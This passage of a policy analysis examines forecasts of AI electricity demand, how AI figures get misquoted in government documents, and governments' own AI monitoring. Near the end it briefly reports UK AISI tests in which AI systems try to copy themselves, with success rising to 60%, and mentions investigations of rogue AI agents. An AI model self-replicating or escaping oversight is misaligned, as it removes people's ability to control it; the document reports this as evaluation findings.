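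Planned sites can need even more power. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and 1.2 GW of power. At 1,000 watts per chip and the same overheads, those chips would need 0.88 to 1.04 GW. Either the newer equipment has higher overheads or the developer left a margin, which a utility also has to provide for.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applies the equipment method to the whole United States. The Energy Act of 2020 required the Energy Department to update the laboratory's 2016 study of data centers, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The laboratory published the update in December 2024 and a newer one, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, in June 2026. In the newer report, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start from the servers shipped each year and assume that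 AI servers last five years on average. They then estimate each server's average power from how busy it is and its idle power draw, and add the building's overhead.

The weak point is the number of chips, which the laboratory gets from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Their analysts estimate it partly by dividing sales revenue by assumed average prices. Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of this data and found that forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, partly because analysts now expect companies to buy fewer, more powerful chips. They also had no data on where custom chips, such as Google's, end up, so their central case places all of them in the United States, although Google sells time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

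### Extending the growth of training compute

The other method starts from the trend in training compute, which Epoch AI measures. A training run's power equals its compute divided by the efficiency of the hardware and the length of the run. The growth rates therefore combine in the same way:

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × duration growth)

EPRI assumes that each year training compute grows by a factor of 4.2, hardware becomes 33–52% more efficient, and training runs get 10–20% longer. With middle values, the power demand of the largest runs grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year (4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15)). EPRI's range is 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, those rates lead to between 4.2 and 15.7 GW after four and three-quarter years. This matches the 4–16 GW that Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts for the largest runs in 2030.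 The International AI Safety Report also includes that forecast.

Most of this range is above the historical trend of 2.2 times a year because EPRI assumes that the length of training runs will grow more slowly than it has. The length of leading runs had been growing by about 50% a year, which spread the same work over more days and held down peak power. EPRI reasons that at that rate, runs would go from around 100 days now to about two years by 2030, and a competitor with newer chips could start later and finish first. It acknowledges that developers might accept smaller runs rather than use more power.

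EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity. At 16 GW, a single training run would need over 1% of US generating capacity. Doubling every year would increase the power needed about a thousandfold in a decade, which EPRI calls clearly unsustainable. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google has already done, but they would still need the same total power.

A forecast for one training run is little help in estimating a country's electricity use, since most chips are doing something else. EPRI estimated total AI capacity in several ways, including from the growth in installed chips and in companies' capital spending. Most of the estimates were about 50 to 70 GW in the United States by 2030, but one that assumed spending would grow only 5% a year was 30 GW.

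### Why the projections disagree

RAND, a US research institute, published the highest of the well-known projections. Its *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) projects that AI data centers could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has a much lower projection. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the electricity use of all the world's data centers will roughly double in five years. The table shows what each projection covers. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy that one gigawatt delivers in 1,000 hours.

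| Projection | Scope | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 2024 | All US data centers | 176 TWh in 2023 (4.4% of US electricity) | 325–580 TWh in 2028 (6.7–12%) |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | All US data centers | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7%) | 649 TWh in 2030 (11.8%); range 521–843 (9.5–15.3%) |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centers worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 (about 3% of world electricity) |
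| RAND, 2025 | AI data centers worldwide | 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 | 327 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | US AI data centers | 5 GW in 2025 | Over 50 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest single training run | About 0.1 GW in early 2025 | 4–16 GW in 2030 |

Some of the disagreement is only about units. Forecasts in terawatt-hours give the energy data centers use in a year, and forecasts in gigawatts give the most power they can draw at once. Using 649 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of the grid connection they ask for, so they convert this to 148 GW of connections. The conversion is easy to get wrong. EPRI gives the Energy Department's 2028 forecast as 45–90 GW in one column of a table and 74–132 GW in the next, but only the second range follows from 325–580 TWh at 50% use.

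RAND's projection is much higher than the IEA's, even when both are expressed as annual electricity use. If AI data centers run at about 70% of capacity, as EPRI assumes, RAND's 327 GW would use about 2,000 TWh a year, twice what the IEA expects from all data centers, including those not used for AI.

EPRI traces RAND's growth rate to a 2024 study by Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who estimated that AI chip production could grow by 30–100% a year, with 70% as the middle case. They were estimating a limit on supply, and RAND used the rate to project demand. RAND's projection rises from 68 GW to 327 GW in three years, or 69% a year, which matches the middle case. Growth of 30% a year would instead give about 150 GW, and 100% would give about 540 GW.

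EPRI used the same 70% growth rate from Epoch but projected only 140 GW, less than half of RAND's figure. The difference comes from the early years. EPRI applied 70% growth throughout, starting from 10 GW, whereas RAND projected that capacity would roughly double during 2025 and then more than triple by 2027.

In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also uses RAND's figure, writing that AI data centers may need "up to 327 GW" by 2030. That figure assumes a middle growth rate, but "up to" presents it as a maximum. ITU also describes about 21 GW in 2025 as more than a fourfold increase on 2023, but this compares RAND's figure for the world with a 2023 figure that ITU had presented as American.

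Projections based on equipment counts can also differ. In early 2025, the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the 649 TWh projected by Smith and colleagues, who used broadly the same method. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip shipments. Their results are also sensitive to how heavily AI servers are used when answering users. Raising that utilization from 20% to 30%, along with the servers' idle power, adds 133 TWh, about 70% of what all US data centers used in 2024.

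The laboratory's record gives officials some idea of how far to trust its projections. Data centers used more electricity in 2018 than in any scenario of its 2016 report, which did not account for the growth of AI servers, according to DatacenterDynamics. The 2024 report's estimates have so far been slightly high, with use in 2024 at the low end of its range. In January 2025 slides titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) explained that forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and construction already under way, but longer ones are much more speculative. Power plants and transmission lines often take longer than three or four years to build.

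### The Energy Department's range in Congress

On April 1, 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI, data centers and electricity (transcript: Hendrix, 2025, *House Hearing on the Economics of AI Data Centers and Power Consumption*). Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, said that data centers had used roughly 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and that the Energy Department expected 6.7–12% by 2028. He included the range, both years and the source, so he quoted the figures better than most people quote METR's.

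He left out Berkeley Lab's (2025) explanation that data centers' share of US electricity would depend on how much the rest of the economy grows, but this did little harm. The low estimate of 325 TWh at 6.7% and the high estimate of 580 TWh at 12% both imply total US consumption of about 4,840 TWh, so the range comes from uncertainty about data centers rather than growth elsewhere in the economy.

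Data centers' forecast share of US electricity use in 2030 depends on how much the rest of the economy uses. Smith and colleagues took total US consumption from the regulator responsible for the grid's reliability, whose figures imply that everything except data centers will use 24% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. If that use stayed flat, data centers' 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total, not 11.8%.

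The four witnesses came from two think tanks, a data center trade group and a consumer organization. One witness, Mark Mills, heads the National Center for Energy Analytics. Its paper *The Rise of AI* argues that most of the new electricity will have to come from natural gas, and that US gas production would need to rise by 10–20%. A forecast of high demand makes it easier to argue for whichever power source can be built fastest, though it doesn't settle which fuel should be used.

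A few days earlier, RAND researchers, including Lennart Heim, had responded to the same White House consultation as METR. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) set out the steps they considered most urgent for expanding the energy supply.

### The UK's compute plan

In the middle scenario of McKinsey's model for DSIT, UK demand for computing capacity rises from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 9.6 GW in 2035, with a range of 7.4 to 13.6 GW.

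DSIT warns of a 5 GW gap between demand and supply in 2030, based on supply of 3.3 GW and the highest demand scenario, 8.5 GW. In an appendix, DSIT reports that McKinsey expects the middle scenario, with demand of 6.3 GW and a gap of 3 GW. In the opening summary, DSIT says only that the UK "could face" the 5 GW gap. The government's press release put the growth in demand at 5.7 times by 2035, which is hard to match to the model. Growth from 2024 is 5.3 times in the middle scenario and 7.5 times in the high one.

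The forecasts support two targets. The government wants at least 6 GW of AI-ready data centers by 2030, close to the middle scenario's total demand, though DSIT doesn't explain how it chose the number. The government also wants 20 times as much public computing capacity for researchers. DSIT writes that a projected 22-fold rise in public-sector demand "underpins" this target, and lists Epoch AI among the model's sources for public demand.

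The dates weaken the case that Epoch's data led to a government commitment. The government adopted the 20-fold target in January 2025, six months before DSIT published its evidence. The forecast may have existed privately before the target was set, or it may have been used to justify a number that ministers had already chosen. The 22-fold rise is also from the high scenario, and the gap between demand and planned capacity is smaller in the others.

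Some of DSIT's electricity figures are wrong. It estimates that training GPT-4 in the UK would cost about £9.5 billion, assuming a 1 GW data center at £9.50 per watt. Yet a few pages earlier it cites Epoch for an estimate that training such a model takes 10 to 100 MW. EPRI puts GPT-4's cluster at 22 MW, which would cost about £210 million at DSIT's price per watt. DSIT also says that "AI-optimised" data centers will use 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, but the IEA's projection of about that size covers all data centers.

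In July 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that AI would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher*, calculated that this implied less than 2 grams per kilowatt-hour, when the government's aim for the grid in 2030 was 50 grams. DSIT deleted the estimate after he asked about it. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), a list of corrections, gives a new figure of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9–3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. The upper figure averages 12.3 million tonnes a year, 87 times the old estimate for 2035, so the factor in Bambridge (2026), *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, is roughly correct.

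The correction did not change the demand forecast, which still comes straight from McKinsey's model. DSIT took its figures for emissions per unit of electricity partly from the energy department, but it is much less clear that the energy department used DSIT's data. Gabbatiss reports that the government's plan for its 2035 climate target noted that growth in AI was "not factored into" the emissions projections. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, has said that the modeling of overall electricity demand covers new data centers, but emissions projections that left out AI can't have used McKinsey's 9.6 GW.

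Other countries state their plans in money. DSIT reports that France is investing €109 billion in AI infrastructure. EPRI estimates that $371 billion buys about 10 GW of AI capacity, so France's investment, roughly $120 billion, would pay for about 3 GW. French energy planners would need a conversion like this to know what to build, and the result depends on the price of Nvidia's chips.

### Requests to join the grid

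Planners can also count the data centers that have asked for a grid connection. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, found proposals for about 140 new data centers, which would need 50 GW if companies built them all. Average British demand in 2025 was about 37 GW. Ofgem expects many of the projects to fail for lack of money or planning permission. It considers 71 of them mature, and these would need about 20 GW, still well above the 13.6 GW in McKinsey's highest scenario for 2035.

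Texas has a much longer queue, of about 474 GW, and paused approvals in August 2026. The queue is more than three times the 148 GW of connections that Smith and colleagues expect all US data centers to need in 2030. The whole country has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity.

Queues of requests to connect to the grid overstate future demand. Applying costs little compared with building, and a developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a site first has reason to apply to several. Some applicants have neither financing nor a customer. Those who do build request enough power to cover their equipment's peak plus a margin, then use about half of it on average. To forecast demand, planners have to correct for all of this, but there is little public data on how many proposed projects get built.

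### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If a forecast is too high, utilities build plants and lines they don't need, and ordinary customers may pay for them; if it is too low, the risk of blackouts rises. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes both risks. If a utility spent $3 billion to serve new data centers and half of them never opened, recovering the wasted $1.5 billion from a million households would cost each one $1,500.

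The developers who supplied the optimistic numbers may pay nothing. Regulators can change that by requiring them to guarantee payment for the power they request, backed by bonds or insurance. This would also shorten the queue by discouraging speculative requests.

Forecasts that are too low can cause problems besides blackouts. Some British developers who struggled to get a grid connection have reportedly turned to private gas supplies. The resulting emissions would come from a sector whose emissions the government originally estimated at close to zero.

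### How much planning rests on forecasting groups

The Energy Department's forecast depends very little on forecasting groups. Smith and colleagues thank IDC, Omdia and S&P Global for their input data, and the IEA also counts chip shipments. Both institutions can explain their results in terms of physical equipment, so their forecasts for the next few years deserve more weight than forecasts that extend past trends.

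Forecasting groups matter more to people who plan for individual sites or look further ahead. The power industry got its figure of 4–16 GW for one training run from Epoch's work with EPRI, and Epoch's chip-production estimate reached the UN through RAND. DSIT relied on Epoch both through McKinsey and directly, for example for its disputed estimate of the energy a chatbot query uses. Planners need to check these figures as carefully as any others. EPRI, for instance, puts current US AI capacity at 5 GW on one page and 10 GW three pages later.

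The projections depend more on companies. Market analysts build their shipment data from manufacturers' reports, factory capacity and interviews with people in the industry, and most utilities learn about new sites from the developers. Stargate, the $500 billion project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, came up in both opening statements at the House hearing. A national laboratory's projection based on chip sales will also be wrong if buyers cancel their orders.

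Officials can measure how much electricity data centers use now without these sources. For the UK government's *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain 2020 to 2024*, statisticians matched a list of data centers to electricity meter readings. Such data can show within a year or two whether demand is following McKinsey's middle scenario or its high one, though it can't predict demand in 2030.

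## Which other AI figures have been misread in policy documents, and how did the errors arise?

Officials and witnesses who quote METR's time horizons usually leave out the success rate. With other AI figures, officials have quoted old values as current, dropped the assumptions behind an estimate, and confused an amount of computation with a computing speed. Journalists and campaigners have read a scenario as a forecast. Some official forecasters, by contrast, have expected too little growth.

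### Ten times a Google search

The most widely repeated error concerns the electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question. The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published that January, put a typical Google search at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) and a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh. S&P Global (2024) quoted the agency's conclusion that 9 billion searches a day at the higher figure would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. That is slightly too high, because the total would be 9.5 TWh and ordinary searches already use about 1 TWh, so the increase would be 8.5 TWh.

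The bigger problem is the 2.9 Wh figure, which EPRI also published, along with the same tenfold comparison with Google. In February 2025, AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited the comparison to the IEA. A month later, Euronews (2025) credited the 2.9 Wh to EPRI and added the calculation of nearly 10 TWh without naming the IEA. Someone who read both articles could have thought that two respected bodies had reached the same result separately. Epoch AI traces the popular figure of about 3 Wh to one 2023 calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries, who converted the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs into energy use.

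Epoch AI repeated the calculation in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 10^14 FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second but achieves perhaps a tenth of that when answering users, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time. At 1,050 watts, including power for the server and building, that uses about 0.3 Wh.

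| Assumption | De Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) | 500 tokens (about 400 words) |
| Length of the input | 4,000 tokens | Short enough to ignore |
| Parameters in use | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Power per chip | 800 watts, the server's maximum | 1,050 watts, 70% of the maximum with overheads |
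| Energy per query | About 3 Wh | About 0.3 Wh |

The longer answer accounts for a factor of four and the larger model for a factor of 1.75, which together explain roughly a sevenfold difference. Better chips and the other assumptions explain the rest. Few people ask a chatbot for 1,500 words, and in a large set of conversations that Epoch cites, the average answer was under 300 tokens.

A query can still use 3 Wh. Epoch's method gives 1 to 4 Wh under less favorable assumptions, and about 2.5 Wh for a question about a 10,000-token document. So de Vries's figure describes a long exchange on early-2023 hardware. The IEA and EPRI omitted those conditions and presented it as the energy used by any request.

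Companies later published numbers close to Epoch's. Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT request, according to The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search*. Google gave 0.24 Wh for the median text question to its Gemini chatbot. Both companies benefit from low figures and outsiders can't check them, but Epoch had reached about the same value from public information. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* misreports Altman's figure as 0.034 Wh, a tenth of what he wrote.

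### Old values in new documents

In July 2025, months after Epoch had published its estimate, the European Parliament briefing *AI and the energy sector* repeated the tenfold comparison, stating that a ChatGPT query "uses 10 times more electricity than a traditional Google search". It added that this depends on how complex the question is and whether it involves text or multimedia. The caveat is correct, but readers can't tell from it that the comparison is old.

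Both figures in the comparison appear to be old. The Decoder notes that Altman's 0.34 Wh is about what a Google search used in 2009, which suggests that the usual 0.3 Wh for a search also dates from then. If so, the briefing used the present tense to compare a chatbot from early 2023 with a search engine from 2009. With Epoch's figure for the chatbot, the ratio is about one to one.

The IEA has since changed its position, estimating in its 2026 report that running every conventional internet search as a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year. This is a loose upper limit, since at 9 billion searches a day it allows about 1.2 Wh per query. The agency probably counted more searches than in 2024 or left a wide margin. According to Hannah Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA also quotes the two company figures. But the report's summary omits the earlier estimate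 of almost 10 TWh, so a reader who has both reports must work out which number replaced the other.

In March 2026, *ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users handle billions of daily queries* (Panda, 2026) still presented the tenfold comparison as a new study's finding. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* did better by putting a year on the number. It gives 2.9 Wh as an estimate for 2024, followed by newer and lower measurements.

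*Information is Power* (2026), a paper addressed to Congress by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a subtler mistake. It says that estimates of energy per query range from 0.24 to 3 Wh "depending on the methodology used". Epoch says it used a methodology similar to de Vries's, with newer facts and clearer assumptions, so much of the spread comes from the age of the estimates and the length of the answers. The paper is right that better official data would help, but a legislator could wrongly conclude that experts can't agree on how to do the calculation.

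DSIT's 2025 comparison with Moore's law used OpenAI's old doubling time of 3.4 months. This is harder to excuse because the UK government had already cited the newer, slower trend in 2023. Heim, writing for policymakers in 2024, gave a doubling time of roughly six months.

Over ten years, doubling every six months gives growth of about a million times, while doubling every 3.4 months gives about 40 billion times. DSIT used the rate only to show that demand for computing is growing fast, which is true at either rate, but using it to plan capacity for 2035 would give an absurd answer.

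The OECD cited the same OpenAI analysis, among other sources, in a paper on national computing capacity. It writes that the computation needed to train modern systems has grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. This could fit either OpenAI's rate or the slower one, depending on the end date, since growth of 300,000 times takes about five years at OpenAI's rate and nine at the slower one. The paper also mistakenly gives the total computation in "floating-point operations per second", which is a unit of speed.

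The mistake is harmless there because a ratio of two quantities is the same whatever the unit. It would matter if somebody made it when describing a compute threshold. A developer can reach 10^25 FLOP with a few thousand H100 chips in a few months, whereas 10^25 FLOP per second would take ten billion H100s running at full speed.

### AI 2027 and its readers

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of human-level AI arriving within a few years, is a scenario, which means it follows one possible course of events in detail. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A forecast instead gives a probability for an event, so people can later check a set of forecasts against what happened.

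Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, himself blurred the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. When the host of the Lawfare podcast asked him what future we can expect, he called *AI 2027* "a scenario forecast", one of many possible ones. The year in the title adds to the confusion.

Journalists and campaigners then dropped what was left of the qualification. The New York Times printed its interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, went further. It acknowledged that the authors were uncertain, but asked readers to "look at the news" and called the scenario "a timeline we need to take seriously". Google's push to win a "final race to AGI" and better AI agents are evidence that companies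 are trying hard and making progress, but weak evidence about whether the scenario's later steps will happen on schedule.

The scenario's effect on politicians is less clear. People who had hoped it would build support for a pause in AI development disagreed about Vice President JD Vance's reaction. Some called the scenario a failure because he worried that a pause would help China. Others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

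In June 2025, less than three months after the scenario came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held its hearing on AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains plenty of alarm. But to show members what AI beyond human control might look like, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from the film *The Matrix*, which he called a "nightmare scenario" that should wake Congress up.

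Mark Beall, a witness from the AI Policy Network, told members that nobody knows when AGI might arrive, but he also referred to a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced capabilities may come sooner than anyone is prepared for. He gave no names, date or probability for this consensus, so members could not check it later or compare it with other forecasts. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

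*AI 2027* may have contributed to this mood, but so did warnings from company executives and Nobel laureates, which Beall mentioned. There is much less evidence that officials mistook the scenario for a prediction than that headline writers did.

Kokotajlo was more careful in his Senate testimony, where he gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which leaves an equal chance that it happens later or never. Anyone who treats *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027 is therefore holding him to an earlier date than the one he now gives. If 2027 passes without the events in the story, critics will probably call the forecast a failure, but a fair judgment would depend on the probabilities he gave.

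### Thresholds and danger

Compute thresholds are easy to mistake for the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The EU's term for models above 10^25 FLOP, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", encourages this mistake, and most people who see this term will never read the recital that describes compute as an approximation.

Suppose one model was trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and another with 1.01 × 10^25. The amounts differ by 2%, far less than the 30% error that the Commission accepts in developers' estimates. Yet only the second gets the label, and a minister could easily tell the public that the first is safe.

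The researchers who supported compute thresholds didn't claim that compute measures danger. Heim recommended counting only the compute for the main training run, even though later fine-tuning can greatly improve a model, because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every change. That choice makes sense for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but it would be a strange way to measure how dangerous the finished model is.

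The researchers' recommendations for updating the threshold also suggest that it doesn't mark the point where models become dangerous. If models became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, the figure would need to change only when researchers learned more about the danger, but Erben and colleagues want regular reviews mainly so that the threshold keeps identifying the most advanced models. I think lawmakers deserve more blame for this error than researchers or the press, because lawmakers chose the name. A label such as "model subject to review" would have described the rule better.

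Energy per chatbot query is also a misleading guide to AI's total electricity demand, even when the figure is correct. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per query and a billion messages a day, ChatGPT needed about 12.5 MW to answer users in early 2025. At the older estimate of 2.9 Wh, it would have needed about 120 MW. Both are tiny compared with AI's total demand, which Epoch AI puts at tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026. National electricity projections avoided this error because they are mostly based on server counts.

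The IEA estimates that generating video, reasoning through a problem or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one request in a thousand used a thousand times the energy, those requests would roughly double the total. An official who learns that chatbot queries use little energy could therefore wrongly conclude that governments don't need to plan for AI's electricity use.

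The ITU handled energy figures better than most. Its 2025 report used a low estimate of 0.2 Wh per request and called the energy needs of typical chatbot use negligible. The ITU then asked readers to consider a future in which a billion people each have ten AI agents making requests for them.

### When officials expected too little

In the same month that it published the 2.9 Wh figure, the IEA forecast that US electricity demand would grow by 1% a year in 2025 and 2026. A year later it doubled the forecast to about 2% a year for 2025 to 2027. The IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity* explains that the agency now expected US demand in 2026 to be around 100 TWh higher than it had forecast. Strong growth in data centers was one major reason.

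The agency overestimated the energy of a chatbot answer and underestimated the growth in national demand at about the same time. The underestimate, 100 TWh, was more than ten times the energy the agency thought it would take to turn every Google search into a ChatGPT request. Data centers account for only part of that 100 TWh. Still, the error would have mattered much more to grid planners who had relied on the 1% growth figure than to people who had relied on the 2.9 Wh figure for a chatbot answer.

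The IEA's correction was also better. It gave the old forecast, the new one, the difference and the reasons in a few sentences, so anyone who had used the old number knew how to adjust. The agency's projections for data centers have held up since. Data centers' electricity use grew by 17% worldwide in 2025, in line with its April 2025 projection.

The International AI Safety Report also forecast too low when it extended METR's trend at the older seven-month doubling time. Like the IEA, it relied on recent growth that turned out to be slower than what followed. These errors attracted less attention than the tenfold comparison, perhaps because low forecasts don't make alarming headlines.

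### Who can correct the figures

Forecasting groups have responded to misreadings mainly by publishing more explanation. Epoch AI showed every assumption in its 2025 calculation and linked to a spreadsheet where readers could see the results of other assumptions. It also charted energy use by query length, which makes it harder to quote one number for all queries. METR has published replies to misreadings, and the Forecasting Research Institute has corrected a report.

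Epoch AI also publishes material for people who won't read a long study. It released 38 *Data Insights* in 2025, each with one chart and one main finding, and describes them as "citable sources". They give a busy official something more recent than a newspaper article, but a short page with one finding is easy to quote without its conditions.

But the groups can't edit government documents, and an official who copies a number from an older report may never see the newer page. DSIT corrected its emissions estimate only after a journalist asked about it. Questioning the office that published a number may do more to fix an error than writing another explainer.

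New explanations can also lead to errors. Epoch's July 2026 guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh. That is twice Epoch's earlier figure of 0.3 Wh, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the earlier figure left out. A briefing writer who compared the two figures could easily report that chatbots had become half as efficient in 17 months.

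## Can governments track AI progress without outside groups?

Officials usually can't check the figures they quote from forecasting groups, because they have no measurements of their own. The UK has gone furthest in changing this. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before release and publishes its own trend data. But UK AISI used METR's method for its best-known trend, and it has used Epoch AI's estimates where companies keep their training compute secret.

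### The 2021 proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark urged governments to measure AI as routinely as they measure inflation or road traffic. They said the ways officials learned about AI, such as convening experts, were too ad hoc and slow.

For AI already in use, they wanted data on bias, reliability, harm and its spread through the economy. For AI still in research, they suggested tracking benchmark results, publications, and who controls the talent, data and computing power. They also wanted officials to ask what might become possible in two to five years.

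Measurements would need to be repeated, because a single test can't show a trend. Face recognition is one example. In 2018 Gender Shades, a project outside government, found that several companies' systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, and NIST then repeated the project's work on a much larger scale.

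Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house teams to answer policymakers' own questions and to leave the public sector with staff who understood the technology. They accepted that universities and companies would do some of the work, provided governments set the objectives and kept the core datasets and tools.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to see no more of a company's systems than an ordinary customer could. That part of their proposal is now out of date, because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone can buy them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite position and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Without such reporting, a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. According to the paper, benchmarks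 also often miss important abilities, so a government that only collected test scores could still be surprised.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, if governments did nothing, surprised lawmakers would legislate in a hurry and private companies would pay for measurement that served their own interests. The EU's 10^25 threshold, which appeared in the last days of negotiations, fits the first prediction fairly well. The second is only half right, because others did take on the measurement, but the main forecasting groups are nonprofits. Clark's company does now supply some of the most quoted figures about its own models.

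### What governments have built

UK AISI is part of DSIT, the technology ministry. According to AISI, it has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity, and more than £15 million for outside research grants. It has tested over 30 advanced systems since November 2023.

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, to maintain current operations. Inflation reduces what a flat budget buys, and testing gets more expensive as models take on longer tasks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, but did not specify the period it would cover. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year over that period.

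The same Budget funded other items on Whittlestone and Clark's list. The Treasury set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. A new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

The US counterpart is much smaller, and its leadership has been unstable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris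 Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

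A bill in Congress could make CAISI more secure by writing it into law and authorizing its funding. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position but buys much of its expertise from outside. It has a contract with METR and has paid Epoch for consultations, and outside experts wrote the Joint Research Centre's compute studies. The AI Act also gives it a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or qualifies as a systemic-risk model.

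The OECD launched its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. Experts rate AI systems on five-level scales for nine kinds of human ability, including language, problem solving and handling objects. The scales are more useful to an education or labor ministry than a time horizon is, because they cover abilities that software tasks leave out. But a system can improve a lot without moving up a level, so officials can't use the indicators to calculate a doubling time or to notice quickly that progress has sped up.

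### UK AISI's own trend data

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of its results over time, covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which an AI system tries to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

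UK AISI's biology results are harder for forecasting groups to match. The institute had people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible plan than those with only the internet. The institute also checked some AI-written procedures in a laboratory. It withheld the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

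The Trends Report also left out the names of the models, so nobody else can check a particular score. METR and Epoch name the models they evaluate. An official who reads the report learns how quickly the best systems are improving, but not which company's model to worry about.

Outside data fills several of the report's gaps. UK AISI used it to estimate how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones. It estimated four months from the Artificial Analysis index, a private company's combined benchmark score, and up to eight months from METR's tasks. AISI has since measured the lag itself, at least for cyber skills, and puts it at four to seven months for recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

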